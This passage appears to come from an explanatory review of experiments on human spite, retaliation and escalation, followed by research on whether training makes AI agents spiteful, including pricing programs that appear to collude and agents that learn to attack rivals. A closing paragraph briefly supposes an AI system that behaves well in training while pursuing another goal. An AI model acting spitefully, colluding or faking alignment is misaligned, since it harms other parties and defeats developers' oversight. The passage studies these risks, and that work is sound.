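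| | Proposer learns of the refusal | Proposer doesn't learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watches | 59 | 58 |
| Nobody watches | 53 | 31 |

The refusal rate stayed above 50 percent when either audience was present and fell sharply only when both were absent. This is good evidence for face-saving, at least when it costs only 2 yuan.

Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining 31 percent to negative emotions such as anger, but that figure is probably too high. In a questionnaire about other possible offers, 36 percent of the students in the completely private group said they would refuse 2 yuan out of 10, and 26 percent said they would refuse 9. Students offered 9 have no reason to feel cheated. Those who said they would refuse it may have disliked taking more than their share, or they may have answered carelessly, since the questionnaire didn't affect their pay.

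A more recent experiment found that people rarely refused unfair offers when refusing didn't hurt the proposer. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023) ran ten sessions with 14 to 18 people each, who played 48 games with changing partners. The proposer chose between an even split and keeping 80 percent, without knowing whether a refusal would cost him anything. Responders knew, but had no reason to expect better offers in one version of the game than in the other. They refused 33.3 percent of the unfair offers when refusing hurt the proposer and 6.5 percent when it didn't.

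Participants reported more anger in the impunity game, where they refused less often. Unfair offers made some of them frown, but frowning didn't predict who would refuse. Buskens and colleagues conclude that people refuse because of what the refusal does to the proposer, and that anger doesn't override their preferences.

It isn't clear why one team found 30 to 40 percent and the other found 6.5 percent. Yamagishi's team had attributed an earlier disagreement of this kind to whether the instructions used the words "accept" and "reject", but Buskens's team used those words too. Repetition may matter, because someone who wants to make a gesture may be willing to give up money once but not in each of 24 impunity games. People who play both games will also almost certainly notice that refusing in the impunity game doesn't reduce what the proposer gets.

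In both studies, people refuse much less often when refusing no longer hurts the proposer, and *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* reports the same pattern. Refusals fall by between about half and four-fifths.

The 33.3 percent figure is also the best evidence here that reputation isn't the whole explanation. Proposers learned only their total score, and only after all 48 games, so they couldn't learn anything from a refusal or find out which responders were tough. Responders still gave up 2 to take away 8. By the earlier price rules, a spite coefficient of 0.2 is enough to produce that choice, and so is a moderate dislike of being behind (*e* = 1/3 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula).

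It is harder to say whether the refusers are spiteful or fair-minded. In Buskens's experiment, people who generally cared about others' payoffs refused more often when an offer fell short of what they expected, which suggests fairness. But *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012), another study by Yamagishi's group, found no correlation between refusing unfair offers and behaving generously in other games. Its subjects' explanations suggested that they refused because they did not want to accept an inferior position. *Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) found that extraordinarily altruistic adults punished unfair offers no more often than other people did.

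### Paying to destroy someone's money

An ultimatum responder hurts someone who has treated her badly. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) studied what people would do to someone who had only been lucky. According to Reason (2002), groups of four started with nearly equal amounts, bet on a computer, and saw two members receive extra cash. Each player could then pay to "burn" the others' money.

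A majority of people paid to destroy other people's money. *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning* (Celse, 2021) puts the share at two-thirds. According to innovations-report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, most carried on even at the maximum price of 25 pence per pound destroyed, the point at which the economists had expected them to stop. The price elasticity was mostly below one, so doubling the price generally cut the amount burned by less than half, and people spent more on burning as it became more expensive.

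The players who had gained most burned the money of rich and poor players alike, perhaps because they expected others to burn theirs. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed this motive by carrying out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random afterwards. A player whose decisions counted could not lose money to anyone else's burning, so she had nothing to retaliate for. Almost half of the subjects still burned money, destroying about 23 percent of the others' earnings.

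These results fit poorly with the conclusion that people rarely retaliate when they lose by chance, since the lucky players had done nothing wrong. The difference may be that the targets here were often visibly richer. Three-quarters of Zizzo's subjects seemed to take more from people who had more, which envy or a dislike of inequality could explain without any blame. People may also have pressed the button because it was unusual and the experiment gave them little else to do.

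In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, the economists Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh tried to remove every ordinary reason for destroying another player's money. Two players each received some money and repeatedly decided, at the same time, how much of the other's to destroy. In one version, the computer also destroyed money at random, so victims couldn't tell who was responsible. Players in that version destroyed money in almost 40 percent of their decisions. When victims could see what had happened, destruction was rare and soon disappeared. A summary quoted in Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016) attributes this to fear of retaliation.

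On the reputation view, harm should stop when nobody can trace it, but here it increased. The two findings are compatible because a player who has just lost something may want people to see her hit back, while a player who harms someone without provocation has good reason to hide it.

Repetition makes the 40 percent hard to interpret, because a player whose money had vanished might suspect the other player and take revenge. In *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann used a single round, in which players had to pay to destroy the other's money. Destruction still rose significantly when chance might have destroyed the money anyway, apparently because some people want to do harm but need an excuse. A spite coefficient can't explain this increase. Paying to destroy money that might disappear anyway does less harm on average, so a spiteful player should be less willing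 to pay.

*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* reports that between 10 and 40 percent of people behaved spitefully in earlier experiments, which rarely made spite costly. This wide range suggests that the share depends heavily on the game.

### Whether retaliation feeds on itself

A feud keeps growing only if each act of retaliation provokes, on average, at least one more. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), the economist Nikos Nikiforakis measured the first step of this process. Members of a group chose how much to pay into a fund that benefited everyone, and could then pay to reduce the earnings of members who had contributed too little. In one version, those who had been punished could pay to punish their punishers.

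Punished players retaliated after about a quarter of punishments. If every later act had the same one-in-four chance of provoking retaliation, most quarrels would end after the first punishment, and each punishment would lead on average to only 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of a further act.

The threat of retaliation did much more damage than one would expect from these numbers. Cooperative players became less willing to punish freeloaders, cooperation collapsed, and groups earned less than groups whose members could not punish. Nikiforakis thinks people retaliate partly to discourage further punishment and partly for the sake of retaliating.

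His players could retaliate only once. In *Altruistic Punishment and the Threat of Feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) let players keep retaliating over several stages. The prospect of a feud again made people less willing to punish, and those who did punish tried to do it in ways that would keep a feud from spreading. In a third experiment, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) made it unclear what a fair contribution was, and punishment became much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud. A player may accept punishment she thinks she deserved, but she sees it as an attack if she thinks she was following the right rule.

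In *Vendettas*, Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014) set up a purer conflict, in which two players each had some chance of winning a prize and could attack to lower the other's chance. Retaliation led to the worst possible outcome in 60 percent of cases, although selfish players should never have reached it. The size of the prize made no difference. Players who could express their feelings attacked less, even though strong feelings predicted attacks.

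The quarter is a share of single replies and the 60 percent is a share of whole contests, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is still large. A punished freeloader can end the conflict by contributing more, which also benefits the person who punished her. Two rivals for one prize can't end theirs this way, because each attack takes something the victim wants back.

Lacomba, Lagos, Reuben and van Winden (2014), in *On the Escalation and De-escalation of Conflict*, studied what happens after a player loses. Their players divided resources between producing wealth and fighting over it. In some versions, a defeated player could destroy her resources before the winner took them. When players met only once, this option could reduce fighting and increase total wealth, because a victory is worth less if it may yield nothing. The threat of destruction therefore worked as a deterrent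 even though the loser had no future meeting in which to benefit from carrying it out.

When the same players met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a violent start. For that to happen, someone first had to leave herself open to attack, and winners had to choose not to take what the losers had. Whether a loser stopped fighting therefore depended partly on how the winner treated her.

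### Spite or attitude to risk

Spite and risk aversion can lead to the same bids in an ordinary first-price auction, but Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, found an auction where they have opposite effects on bids.

A *second-price all-pay auction* is a war of attrition in which the players write down their stopping points in advance, so both pay the lower bid. A higher bid loses more if it fails, so a risk-averse player should bid less than a risk-neutral one. A spiteful player should usually bid more, because they also dislike the rival's profit when they lose.

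Suppose each player's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A selfish, risk-neutral player with value *v* should bid

−ln(1 − *v*) − *v*.

If the scale runs to 100 instead, someone who values the prize at 50 should bid about 19.

Kirchkamp and Mill had 138 people play this auction for 15 rounds in Jena, and another 106 play a first-price auction. In the all-pay auction, people bid more than predicted for selfish bidders at most values and less at very high ones, which is the pattern expected from spiteful bidders. The best-fitting spite coefficient was 0.664. The formula applies the coefficient only to losers and gives full weight to their own money, so a loser would pay up to 66 cents to take a dollar from the winner. This is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.4 in Waniek and colleagues' formula. Including spite raises the predicted bid at a value of 50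 from 19 to about 62. Adding risk aversion instead didn't improve the fit.

The experimenters also measured each person's spitefulness and attitude to risk beforehand. As predicted, people in the all-pay auction bid more if they were more spiteful and less if they were more risk-averse. In the first-price auction, neither measure was related to how much people overbid on average.

"Spitefulness" may not be a single trait. Kirchkamp and Mill measured spite in three ways: a questionnaire, a choice between payments, and a chance to raise the price that an auction winner pays. The last two were only weakly correlated (0.14), and the questionnaire was not significantly related to either. The overbidding also declined with practice. They estimate that it fell by about 0.4 points a round, from an average of about 15 at the start to 9 at the end. A desire to harm others shouldn't fade within an afternoon,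 so some of the overbidding was probably error.

People may also bid too much because they like winning. In an experiment by Roman Sheremeta (2010), about 40 percent of subjects spent money to compete for a prize worth nothing. Kirchkamp and Mill cite other evidence against this explanation, but they themselves compare only spite and risk.

In the task where people chose between payments, only 18 percent reduced the other person's money, and 12 percent gave up some of their own to do it. Half of the choices let people do harm for free. When harm did cost money, the price was 43 to 67 cents per dollar destroyed, which was higher than in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment. Because so many choices were free, the higher price can't be the whole reason for the low figures. It may have mattered more that nobody had just watched someone else receive a windfall.

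The third measure comes from *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012), which isolates a loser's wish to do harm better than most experiments do. In it, 48 students in Maastricht took part in 16 auctions, in groups of three. Everyone made a first bid, learned the highest one, and then made a final bid. The winner paid the second-highest final bid. If the top bid was 100, someone who had bid 60 could raise her bid to 99 and make the winner pay more, without any risk of winning.

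The loser had no strategic reason to do this. Winners couldn't tell whether a late bid or an early one had set their price, and the students had already made their first bids for all 16 auctions, so they couldn't learn to bid less. She also didn't need to win the item, because she could buy an identical one afterwards at a fixed price.

Students made 383 final bids that weren't attempts to win. Nearly 70 percent of these were either no increase at all or close to the largest increase possible. Of the 45 students who had the chance to be spiteful, six never were and five did as much harm as they could every time. The amount of money at stake for the winner made no difference. Most students were consistent, and 10 of the 12 who changed over the session became more spiteful.

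Kimbrough and Reiss considered whether losers were simply bidding what the item was worth to them, and found that the bids didn't follow the values. Kimbrough told the reporter for Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained* that the finding was an accident, so the experimenters probably didn't nudge people towards spite. But bidders paid nothing to harm the winner. A student who pushes the price to 99 for fun may not be willing to pay even a cent to do so, and losing is hardly a defeat if she can buy the same item elsewhere.

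An average spite coefficient would describe these students badly. If half of a population has a coefficient of zero and the other half has a high one, no player is near the average, and how a contest ends depends on which players are matched.

### When people stop

In *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980), the psychologist Allan Teger reported that bidders in dollar auctions often bid more than the prize was worth. They tended to say they had started for the money, but later they talked about beating the other bidder or not looking foolish. People's accounts of their own motives aren't very reliable, but this change is what we would expect if escalating gives people new reasons to escalate.

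In wars of attrition, by contrast, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2010, *Less Fighting than Expected*) found that subjects gave up earlier than the theory predicts, both when the contest unfolded in real time and when players wrote down their bids in advance. In the first-price all-pay auction, where each player pays her own bid, subjects bid too much, as they had in other studies.

One possible reason is that the theory can require people to risk losing more than the prize is worth. By the formula above, someone who values the prize at 90 should be prepared to lose 140. In Maynard Smith's version, a contestant should be willing to lose more than the prize's value 37 percent of the time. Many people may refuse to consider such a loss when they plan ahead, while a bidder in a dollar auction can reach it by bidding 5 cents more at a time.

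Kirchkamp, however, later found too much bidding in nearly the same contest. The two results agree that subjects bid too little when their values were very high. But they conflict at lower values, so neither "people fight too long" nor "people give up too soon" is a safe general rule.

In a much larger set of contests, people behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2013), in *War of Attrition*, had subjects run firms in a market too small for all the firms to survive. Over 3,300 contests, the less efficient firms usually left first, at close to the predicted times. Describing the payoffs as losses instead of gains made little difference, which is evidence against prospect theory as a general explanation of why losers hold on.

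Falling behind can be a reason to stop. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 in a best-of-three contest, and each player's chance of winning a round is her share of the money spent in it. If the score reaches 1–1, each should spend 25 on the last round and expect a profit of 25. After the first round, then, winning the second is worth 75 to the leader, who would get 100 instead of an expected 25, but only 25 to the loser, who would otherwise get nothing. Solving for the best choices gives these amounts.

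| | Leader | Loser of round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in round 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Spending in round 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Chance of winning round 2 | 75% | 25% |
| Spending in round 3, if they reach it | 25 | 25 |

The loser of the first round should cut her spending by more than two-thirds, and her position is then worth less than 2. Economists call this the discouragement effect. It doesn't require a change of mood, and it disappears if she wins the second round.

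Mago and Sheremeta (2019) tested the idea in *New Hampshire Effect*. The winner of the first round gained an advantage, as predicted, but losing early discouraged people less than it should have. People spent too much in every round, so they spent more in total when the rounds were played one at a time than when all the rounds were played at once, the opposite of what was predicted. Mago and Sheremeta suggest that their subjects were reluctant to abandon what they had already spent, and enjoyed winning for its own sake.

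Small changes to the procedure can help people stop. Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979) had participants invest in the hope of winning a jackpot. Participants quit earlier when they had to choose to continue each time than when their spending continued automatically until they stopped it. A bidder in a dollar auction also has to choose each time, but usually with the rival waiting and no time to think.

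### What makes people concede or escalate

Almost all of these subjects were students playing for small sums, and they seldom lost anything they had cared about before the experiment. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, which combines many such experiments in two meta-analyses, describes them as more varied than experiments on generosity. The direction of an effect is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

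| Condition | Effect on a losing player | How secure |
|---|---|---|
| Her move actually hurts the rival | Escalates more | Secure. Several laboratories agree on the direction, but not on how many people still refuse when it can't hurt him |
| The rival chose to cause her loss | Escalates more | Fairly secure for small sums, though people also burn the money of rivals who were only lucky |
| Someone will learn what she did | Escalates more after an insult | Moderate. Ma and colleagues' experiment is clear, but used 10 yuan |
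| The victim can't trace the harm to her | Does more unprovoked harm | Fairly secure, but the main experiments didn't involve a previous defeat |
| Harm is free or cheap | Escalates more | Fairly secure that more people do free harm than costly harm. Weak on how fast harm falls as the price rises |
| The two sides disagree about what is fair | Feuds become more likely | Tentative. It rests mainly on one experiment |
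| The rival can hit back | Attacks less often in the first place | Secure in group games, but not in two-player contests for one prize, where retaliation often went to the limit |
| She falls behind early in a long contest | Spends less | Moderate. People still spend more than they should |
| She has played the game many times | Overbids less | Moderate. Overbidding shrinks but doesn't disappear, and some people become more spiteful |
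| She must actively choose to continue | Concedes sooner | Tentative. The evidence is old and comes from a different kind of game |

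## Whether training makes agents spiteful

Unlike the students in those experiments, who arrived with whatever spite they had, a learning program starts with none. If it later accepts a loss to harm a rival, the reason must lie in what its developers rewarded, which data they used, or a rule they wrote by hand. Most of the programs described here learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. Developers may also train many versions and keep the best.

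### Four routes

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe four ways training could produce a system that values harm for its own sake.

One way training could make agents spiteful is by rewarding commitment. If other agents believe that a program will accept large losses in a fight, they give way to it more often, so training may favor an objective that makes it accept them. This is the argument about anger, with training in place of natural selection. It requires that other agents can see the disposition and adapt to it. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection doesn't favor such preferences when nobody can observe them. They suggest that training could favor them if it includes many games like chicken, where each driver has less to gain from going straight if the other is likely to do so too.

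Training can also reward spite directly, because in some games a program scores by hurting the other player. Macé and colleagues suggest that training on many zero-sum games could therefore push a program towards a general preference for harming others. But this pressure is hard to find in pure win-or-lose games.

 Suppose exactly one of two players wins, the program wins with probability *p*, and its spite coefficient is α. Its utility under Waniek and colleagues' formula is

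(1 − α)*p* − α(1 − *p*) = *p* − α.

Since α only subtracts a constant in these games, a selfish program and a spiteful one make the same moves and get the same scores. Training on such games therefore can't favor either, and it doesn't determine what the program will do in a game where both players can gain and the difference between selfishness and spite matters.

A third way agents could learn spite is by imitating people. In Buskens and colleagues' experiment, people refused a third of the unfair offers when refusing hurt the proposer. A program trained to predict those people's choices does best by giving refusal the same probability, even if refusing benefits no one. Programs that learn from human ratings could also become spiteful if the raters approve of revenge. Macé and colleagues add that human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and a program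 could copy that mistake.

The last route is faulty generalization, in which a program behaves well in the situations it trained on and badly elsewhere. The paper's example is a "grim trigger", a policy of cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier and a discount factor of 0.9, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 at once. Two rounds of mutual defection afterwards would take away 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42, which is enough to deter the defection, while the grim trigger takes away 18.

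Two programs that have learned to cooperate never punish each other, so they score 3 in every round whether their policy is the grim trigger or the milder punishment, and training doesn't favor the milder one. If a program with the grim trigger is then released and another player defects once by mistake, each side loses 18 instead of the 3.42 it would lose under the milder policy. Macé and colleagues also suggest that a simple preference for punishing defectors may be easier for a network to learn than how to calculate how much punishment deters.

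This argument holds only if defections are very rare in training. If the programs sometimes make random moves, as most do while learning, harsh punishments do happen and lower the punisher's own score.

### Selecting agents that beat their rivals

Developers can create a reason for harm by the way they choose which agents to keep. Suppose *N* agents each get a score, and the developers keep those with the largest lead over the average of the others. An agent that pays *c* to take *h* from one rival lowers its own score by *c* and lowers the others' average by *h*/(*N* − 1). Its lead therefore changes by

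−*c* + *h*/(*N* − 1).

Doing harm helps when *N* is below 1 + *h*/*c*. The table uses *c* = 1 and *h* = 3. Its last column gives the spite coefficient, 1/*N*, that would lead a player to make the same choices.

| Number of agents | Change in lead | Equivalent spite coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −0.67 | 0.10 |

With ten agents, most of the benefit of the attack goes to the eight bystanders, who move up relative to the victim without giving anything up.

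An attack that lowers an agent's own score can still help it if training keeps only the top scorer. Suppose the leader has 10 points, our agent has 9 and the other eight have 5 each. If our agent gives up 1 point to make the leader lose 3, it wins by 8 to 7 instead of losing. But its lead over the others' average falls from 3.44 to 2.78, so a rule that rewarded that lead would count the attack against it.

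The benefit goes mainly to the runner-up. An agent with 5 points could overtake the leader by attacking three times, which would leave it with 2 points and the leader with 1, but the agent with 9 would then come first. Macé and colleagues say that harming the others raises an agent's chance of having the highest score. That is right if the harm is free, but costly harm can use up the points an agent needs to beat everyone else. (An agent with no chance of coming first has nothing left to lose under this rule, so costs don't restrain it either.)

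Biologists reached the first result long before anyone trained agents this way. W. D. Hamilton used "spite" to mean harming oneself in order to harm another more. In his theory, an act that costs the actor *c* and gives the recipient *b* spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same genes. The average over a population of *N* includes the actor, so the other members are on average slightly less likely than that to share its genes, which gives *r* = −1/(*N* − 1). If the act does harm *h*, then *b* = −*h* and the condition becomes *h*/(*N* − 1) > *c*, as above. The economist Mark Schaffer (1988) showed that in a finite population, the evolutionarily stable strategy can maximize a player's advantage over the others instead of its own payoff.

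John Morgan and Kenneth Steiglitz built the comparison directly into a model of evolution, which Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, describes and extends. In the standard model, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population average. In theirs, strategy *i*, with share *x*ᵢ, grows at the rate

Σⱼ (*g*ᵢⱼ − *g*ⱼᵢ)*x*ⱼ,

where *g*ᵢⱼ is what *i* earns when it meets *j*. Only the difference between the two players in each meeting counts.

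Suppose "harmers" give up 1 point to make whomever they meet lose 3, and "peaceful" players do nothing. When a harmer meets a peaceful player, the harmer gets −1 and the peaceful player gets −3. Two harmers get −4 each. In the standard model, a harmer always earns 1 point less than a peaceful player would against the same opponent, so harmers die out. In the spiteful model, harmers take over because they finish 2 points ahead of any peaceful player they meet. Everyone then gets −4 per meeting, compared with 0 in a peaceful population.

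Morgan and Steiglitz also let the rival's payoff count with a weight β between 0 and 1. In this example, harmers spread if β is above 1/3. Christian Hilbe (2011) shows how group size could determine β. If individuals interact and reproduce in random groups of size *N*, his equations amount to giving the rival's payoff a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), even if the whole population is infinite. Harmers then spread in groups of two or three and die out in groups of five or more.

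The strength of selection for harm therefore depends on the size of the group in which agents compete, not on the total number of agents. A developer with ten thousand agents who keeps the higher scorer from each two-player match selects for harm as strongly as a developer with only two.

In Karev's model, populations with different values of β compete. In one prisoner's dilemma the population without spite won, and in another no single degree of spite won. But the spite-adjusted payoff also sets how fast each population grows, so these results depend partly on whether the payoffs are positive or negative, which makes them weak evidence about how much spite would result from selection.

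Spite can spread for other reasons too. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (2021), Fulker, Forber and colleagues simulated individuals who adjust both how they behave and whom they interact with. They found that temporary imbalances in social influence could allow costly harm to spread. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), by Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, shows how favoritism can spread spite. In their model, each player in an ultimatum game offers either 0.5 or 0.1 of the sum and demands at least 0.5 or 0.1. Spiteful players offer 0.1 and demand 0.5, so they can't make a deal with each other. Prejudiced players offer more to each other and demand less. Once this adjustment reaches 0.2, two prejudiced spiteful players offer 0.3 and accept 0.3, so they can trade with each other while still refusing low offers from outsiders. The share of spiteful players then jumps.

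This kind of spite depends on recognizing one's own side. Macé and colleagues expect training to produce something similar when groups of agents compete for scarce resources, or when developers keep the groups that do better than others.

### Harm that earns a reward, and harm written in

Programs rewarded only for their own scores can also learn to attack each other. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind had two programs collect apples in a small simulated world. Each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. Firing earned no reward and took time away from collecting apples. The programs mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire much more often when apples were scarce.

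A program that removes its rival can eat the rival's apples, so the attack is aggressive but not spiteful. It also isn't retaliation as defined here, since the programs attacked whether or not the rival had attacked first. The attacks suggest that scarcity makes harming a rival beneficial to the attacker even when programs are selected on absolute scores.

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes racing drones that learned to block their rivals when rewarded mainly for winning and for passing gates. Once its rival had crashed, a drone slowed from a top speed of 9.9 meters per second to 8.7. It had little to gain from further risk, because the remaining rewards were now guaranteed. This slowdown would be expected if the drones were aggressive only in order to win. It doesn't rule out spite, though, because a drone can do no more harm to a rival that has already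 crashed.

In other experiments, the researchers supplied the motive themselves. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) added Fehr and Schmidt's formula for dislike of inequality to the reward of programs that shared a common resource. In one of their games, programs that lost reward for being behind learned to fine those that took too much. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) instead gives its programs an extra reward for having a better reputation than the others in their group.

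János Kramár and colleagues (2022) programmed retaliation directly into their agents, which played Diplomacy, a board game in which players make agreements that nobody enforces. When another player broke an agreement, a "sanctioning" program changed its objective for the rest of the game and tried to lower that player's chances as well as raise its own. This made breaking agreements much less advantageous. In the terms used here, the program had a positive spite coefficient only after a betrayal. The result shows that such a rule can deter betrayal, but not whether training would have produced the rule.

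### Learning how much to forgive

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) let selfish players learn how often to retaliate. Each player cooperates with probability *p* after the other cooperates and with probability *q* after the other defects. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other's by *b*. After every step, each player changes its *p* and *q* slightly in the direction that would most increase its average payoff.

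Whether training makes a learner more or less cooperative depends on how strongly the others reciprocate. Suppose a rival cooperates with probability *p* after the learner cooperates and *q* after it defects, and let *r* = *p* − *q*. Each extra unit of cooperation then takes *c* from the learner and returns *br*, so cooperating more is worthwhile only if *r* is above *c*/*b*, which is 1/2 in the main simulations.

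The 2,500 learners start with random strategies, and most don't reciprocate enough, so forgiveness collapses at first. If they all learn at the same speed, they end up always defecting. If their speeds vary, some slow learners still reciprocate strongly when forgiveness reaches its minimum, which makes cooperation worthwhile again. The population then approaches "generous tit-for-tat", cooperating almost always after the other player cooperates and about half the time after the other player defects.

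The learners become more forgiving because retaliation also hurts the player who retaliates. Every strategy in the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the opposite of the intended move. Two players who answer every defection with another would turn one such slip into a long series of defections, and would cooperate only half the time on average. Two generous players cooperate 99.8 percent of the time. These learners encounter enough slips to learn a milder response than the grim trigger, which goes uncorrected when nobody ever slips.

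The researchers restricted their learners to strategies that depended only on the rival's last move. An earlier algorithm, LOLA (Foerster and colleagues, 2018), built in more by giving each program an explicit model of how its opponent learns, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts. LOLA programs often learned to play tit-for-tat. Nobody programmed that strategy, but the designers had built in the foresight that makes it attractive.

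### Pricing programs that seem to punish

The best-known case of apparently learned retaliation comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each picks one of 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous period, and learns from its own profits. They usually end up charging well above the competitive price. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

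Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. On average, prices settled about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when they stopped all learning and ran further tests, the results cast doubt on the idea of punishment.

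First, they forced one program to raise its price. This benefits the rival, which gains customers if it keeps its own price. The rival cut its price anyway in 960 of the pairs, much as it had after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same setting. In about nine pairs out of ten, the programs ended up at the same prices, or in the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point, so any disturbance would be followed by a return to high prices. Even pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs, though the random pairs took almost three times as long.

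The programs also did badly against opponents they had not trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, four-fifths of the price increase disappeared. Against an opponent that actually used a grim trigger, 77 percent of the programs undercut it within four periods and were punished permanently. A one-period price cut was rarely profitable, but the best possible plan for deviating would have raised a program's profits by 17.5 percent on average. The programs never found that plan because they had stopped experimenting.

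This happened because each program had learned good responses only to the few price pairs it met often. For other pairs, its table held starting values or the results of a few trials. This supports part of the argument about faulty generalization, since behavior that training never tests can be almost anything, but it doesn't suggest that the untested behavior will be vengeful. A program that responds to a favor by starting a price war would look spiteful, but here the response is closer to random.

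The result may not apply to other kinds of program, because the tests covered only simple lookup tables in one market. In a check on five pairs trained until their strategies stopped changing, the gain from the best deviation shrank to 10.4 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishment rules by hand and found that both fit in the same kind of table, so the programs could have learned to punish properly.

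More modern pricing programs sometimes seem to retaliate strongly enough to make a rival's price cut unprofitable. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used neural networks that can choose any price within a range and generalize from one price to similar ones. They reached high prices in about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for the older method. In 36 percent of the cases tested, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, the programs mostly just charged high prices, and a cut would have raised profits, though usually by only hundredths of a percent. Frick tested only one-period cuts, so a better plan might have been profitable in some of the 36 percent too.

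*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) adopts Calvano and colleagues' interpretation as a working assumption. It measures retaliation by comparing how often a program chooses each action after its rival cooperates and after its rival defects. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0 if the program ignores its rival's move and 1 if it never chooses the same action in both cases. Penalizing this difference in training and adding invented experiences of unpunished price cuts almost eliminated the high prices. The measure shows how much a program's behavior depends on its rival's last move, but not why, so a sanctioning Diplomacy program and a program that had learned tit-for-tat could get the same score.

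### Programs that resign

Some game programs concede, but only under rules set by their designers. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded DeepMind's more general AlphaZero, resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. This was meant to save computing time in training. The threshold adjusted automatically so that the program would have won fewer than 5 percent of the games it resigned. To check this, the designers had it play a tenth of its games to the end.

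Such a program gets the same reward whether it resigns or loses on the board, so training doesn't favor either. If the designers removed the resignation threshold, the program would play every lost game to the last move, even though its objective hadn't changed. Playing on in a lost position is therefore no evidence that a program is stubborn.

A program's moves in a losing position can look like anger. In the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo fell behind and then played several moves that professional players considered plain mistakes, probably because it maximized only its chance of winning. Suppose a sensible move would probably lose by 2 points and has an estimated 1 percent chance of winning. A crude threat would lose by 12 points if the opponent answered it, as any good player would. But the program's search includes some lines in which the opponent doesn't answer,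 so it estimates a 2 percent chance of winning and makes the threat. The extra 10 points don't affect its choice, just as further losses wouldn't affect the choice of any player whose losses had already reached a cap. When every move is almost certain to lose, small errors in the estimates can also decide which one the program chooses.

The same objective leads a program to give up points when it is ahead if doing so makes a win safer. AlphaGo often gave up part of a large lead this way and won by a narrow margin. A player who enjoyed the opponent's defeat would presumably have tried to win by more. Designers can change this behavior without altering anything that resembles a motive. The later Go program KataGo, for example, also gives some weight to the margin.

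### Why the spite might not last

The case against expecting spite from training starts with selection on absolute scores, where developers keep the agents that earn the most points, whatever the others earn. Giving up 1 point to make a rival lose 3 then lowers an agent's score by 1, whether there are two agents or ten thousand. Harmful behavior survives this selection only if it gains the agent something, such as the apples in Leibo's game or better treatment in later rounds. An agent that attacks for those reasons should stop when they no longer apply.

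An agent may not stop attacking if training has turned the attack into a goal. Macé and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. In the first, a system initially picks up rough motives that happen to earn reward, such as harming other agents in certain circumstances, and these later become lasting goals. Developers could then reduce spite by changing the early training, but only if they can predict which motives a system will pick up and what those motives will turn into. In the second, the order of events in training hardly matters, and the system's goals depend on the final training objective and on the kinds of solution neural networks tend to find. An objective that rewards beating others might then produce spite directly.

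Neither account is well established. Macé and colleagues say future research might show that networks never learn motives about other agents' preferences, even after long training in mixed games, or that such motives disappear when a system's goals settle. A system that understood its training well enough could also behave as the developers wanted while pursuing some other goal. The developers would then learn little about its values from further training. Macé and colleagues recommend continued work on spite mainly because some ways of reducing it may take few resources, but they aren't confident that it can be reduced in a system whose goals have already gone wrong.

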